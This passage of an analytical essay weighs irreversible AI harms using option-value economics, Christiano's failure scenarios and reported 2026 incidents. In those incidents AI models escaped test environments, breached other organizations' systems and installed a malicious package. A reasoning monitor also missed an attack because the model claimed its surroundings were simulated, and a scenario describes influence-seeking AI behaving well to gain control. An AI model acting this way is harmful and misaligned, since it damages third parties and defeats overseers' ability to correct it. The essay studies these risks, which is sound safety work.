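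That hour was only the time it took to remove the package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. The company found all three on 24 July and notified the victims three days later. The two organizations it first reached had not noticed anything. A fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had finished long before anyone could have corrected them.

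### The value of keeping a choice open

People can sometimes wait and learn more before making a decision that might cause irreversible harm. Two papers showed that this option has a value that ordinary cost-benefit calculations leave out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

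A company faces a similar choice when it considers publishing a model's weights, which it could not recall. Suppose publication would earn $4 million in the first six months. After that, it would earn another $10 million if the model has no serious exploit, or cost $30 million if it has one. The chance of a serious exploit is 20%. The company could instead offer the model only on its own servers for six months, which would earn nothing extra but would reveal any serious exploit.

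| Choice | No serious exploit (80%) | Serious exploit (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $14 million | −$26 million | $6 million |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if no exploit appears | $10 million | 0 | $8 million |

Waiting is worth $2 million more on average than publishing now, but a company that compared only the first two rows would publish, since $6 million is better than nothing.

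Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the option value as the benefit of being able to act on what one learns:

E[max(publish, hold)] − max(E[publish], E[hold]).

E means the average over the possible outcomes, and "publish" and "hold" are the values of those two choices after the first six months. A company that learns whether there is an exploit can choose the better action in each case, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = $8 million. A company that waits but learns nothing has to make one choice for both cases. Publishing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 million and holding is worth nothing, so its best choice is to publish. The option value is the difference between $8 million and $2 million, which is $6 million. It can't be negative, because a company that knows the outcome can always make the same choice as one that doesn't.

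Publishing now can still be better than waiting. If publication earned $7 million in the first six months instead of $4 million, publishing now would be worth $9 million, which is more than waiting would be worth, even though the option value would still be $6 million. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the option value with the net benefit of waiting, and they quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action can be worth taking.

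Waiting is also less useful if people can learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field contains oil. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on how quickly the first steps produce information. A few exploratory wells may be enough. Similarly, OpenAI's tests had missed the failures of its long-running model, but they appeared when a limited group of employees used it. That supports a small trial that the company can stop much more than it supports publishing the weights.

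The size of the effect varies. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary benefits accurately. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for delay holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade well-being in one period for well-being in another.

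### Could correction fail for good?

Pessimists about continual correction can accept that most repairs work. Christiano, whose low-stakes argument assumes that no small group of decisions matters much, described in *What failure looks like* (2019) how correction could break down.

In the slower of the two scenarios in Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like," AI makes society much better at achieving whatever is easy to measure. Police forces, for example, reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the proxies. As the world becomes more complex, this work becomes too difficult for human reasoning, so people hand it to automated systems that also pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things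 have gone wrong.

The same formula can describe this gradual loss. If each exploit-day permanently removes 0.1% of what people still have, instead of carrying a 0.1% risk of losing everything, then e<sup>−0.6</sup>, or 55%, is left after 20 exploits of 30 days each. The average loss is the same, but it is now a certain loss of 45% instead of a 45% chance of total loss. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, and remarked that humanity cannot sustain many losses of that size. Three losses of 20% leave 51% of the original value, and ten leave 11%.

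The calculation assumes that losses are permanent and that nothing replaces them. Many losses from bad proxies can be reversed, since companies win back customers and governments repeal bad rules. Christiano's more worrying claim is that the lag will grow as repairs become too hard for people. If τ keeps rising, even a small, constant hazard eventually produces a loss. Christiano does not estimate how fast this would happen, so the essay identifies a way for correction to fail without showing that it is likely.

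In the faster scenario, some AI systems seek influence and behave well because that is the best way to gain it. Eventually, society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and people cannot regain control.

Losing the ability to correct is worse than other irreversible losses because it makes τ infinite for every exploit that remains. If the hazard of this loss is only 0.01% per exploit-day, the chance of it happening over the 600 exploit-days in the example is about 6%. Once it happens, any remaining exploit with a constant hazard above zero will eventually cause its own irreversible loss. A low hazard is therefore not enough to make this risk acceptable.

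Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization of a proxy will start to make the outcome worse. They rely on mathematical results showing that this happens under very hard optimization if extreme errors in the proxy are sufficiently more common than extreme success at the real goal. Checking this condition would require a precise measure of the real goal, which developers lack. They therefore want a firm limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

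The mathematical results cover only certain kinds of distribution, so the claim that real AI systems fall into the harmful group is a judgement. There is also a problem with the proposed limit, because if the breaking point can't be located, nobody can be sure that a given limit is below it. The argument gives a good reason to leave a wide margin but little help in deciding how wide it should be.

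The 2026 incidents support part of the pessimists' case. AI models did irreversible harm well within one correction lag, and Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits. But Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. The models were trying to complete the exercises they had been given, and correction remained possible throughout.

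### Barriers, warnings and the cost of waiting

Optimists can answer that a catastrophe requires many failures in a row. Suppose three barriers each miss 10% of the losses that would otherwise occur. If they fail independently, only one loss in 1,000 gets past all three, and the 45% chance in the original example falls to 0.06%. If half of each barrier's misses have a common cause that also defeats the other two, about one loss in 20 gets through and the chance is 3%. That is 50 times as high as with independent barriers, but the barriers still reduce the chance far more than halving the lag would.

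Anthropic's tests of its own defences gave mixed results. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, and the security filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main ones. The original tests were deliberately run without such filters. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package. During that attack, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this mistaken claim.

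Another reason for optimism is that smaller failures usually provide a warning. If near misses are 20 times as common as irreversible losses, a near miss has a 95% chance of coming first. If people notice only one near miss in ten, the chance of a warning before the loss falls to 67%. Christiano adds that people who are good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one, and so might not prepare for a large one.

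Warnings did help in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and found its first three incidents the next day. It later widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew of.

A warning reduces the hazard only if people act on it and the repair works. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, but the incidents still happened. In a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If the hazard in the example fell in the same proportion, the chance of an irreversible loss would fall from 45% to 20%. Anthropic is unsure how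 well these simulations predict real behaviour.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where delay avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Pausing an AI system can do such harm too. Suppose a medical assistant saves two lives a day but has 20 exploits in use at once, each with a 0.1% chance per day of causing an irreversible loss. Pausing it for a 30-day repair would lead to 60 deaths it could have prevented. Leaving it running during the repair carries a 45% chance of an irreversible loss, so the pause saves lives on average only if that loss would kill more than about 130 people.

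At a hazard of 0.001% a day, the chance falls to 0.6%, and the loss would have to exceed about 10,000 lives to justify a pause. Few faults in a medical assistant could do that much damage, so the hospital should usually keep using it. Losing the ability to correct a widely used, very capable system could do far more damage, which might justify a pause even at this hazard.
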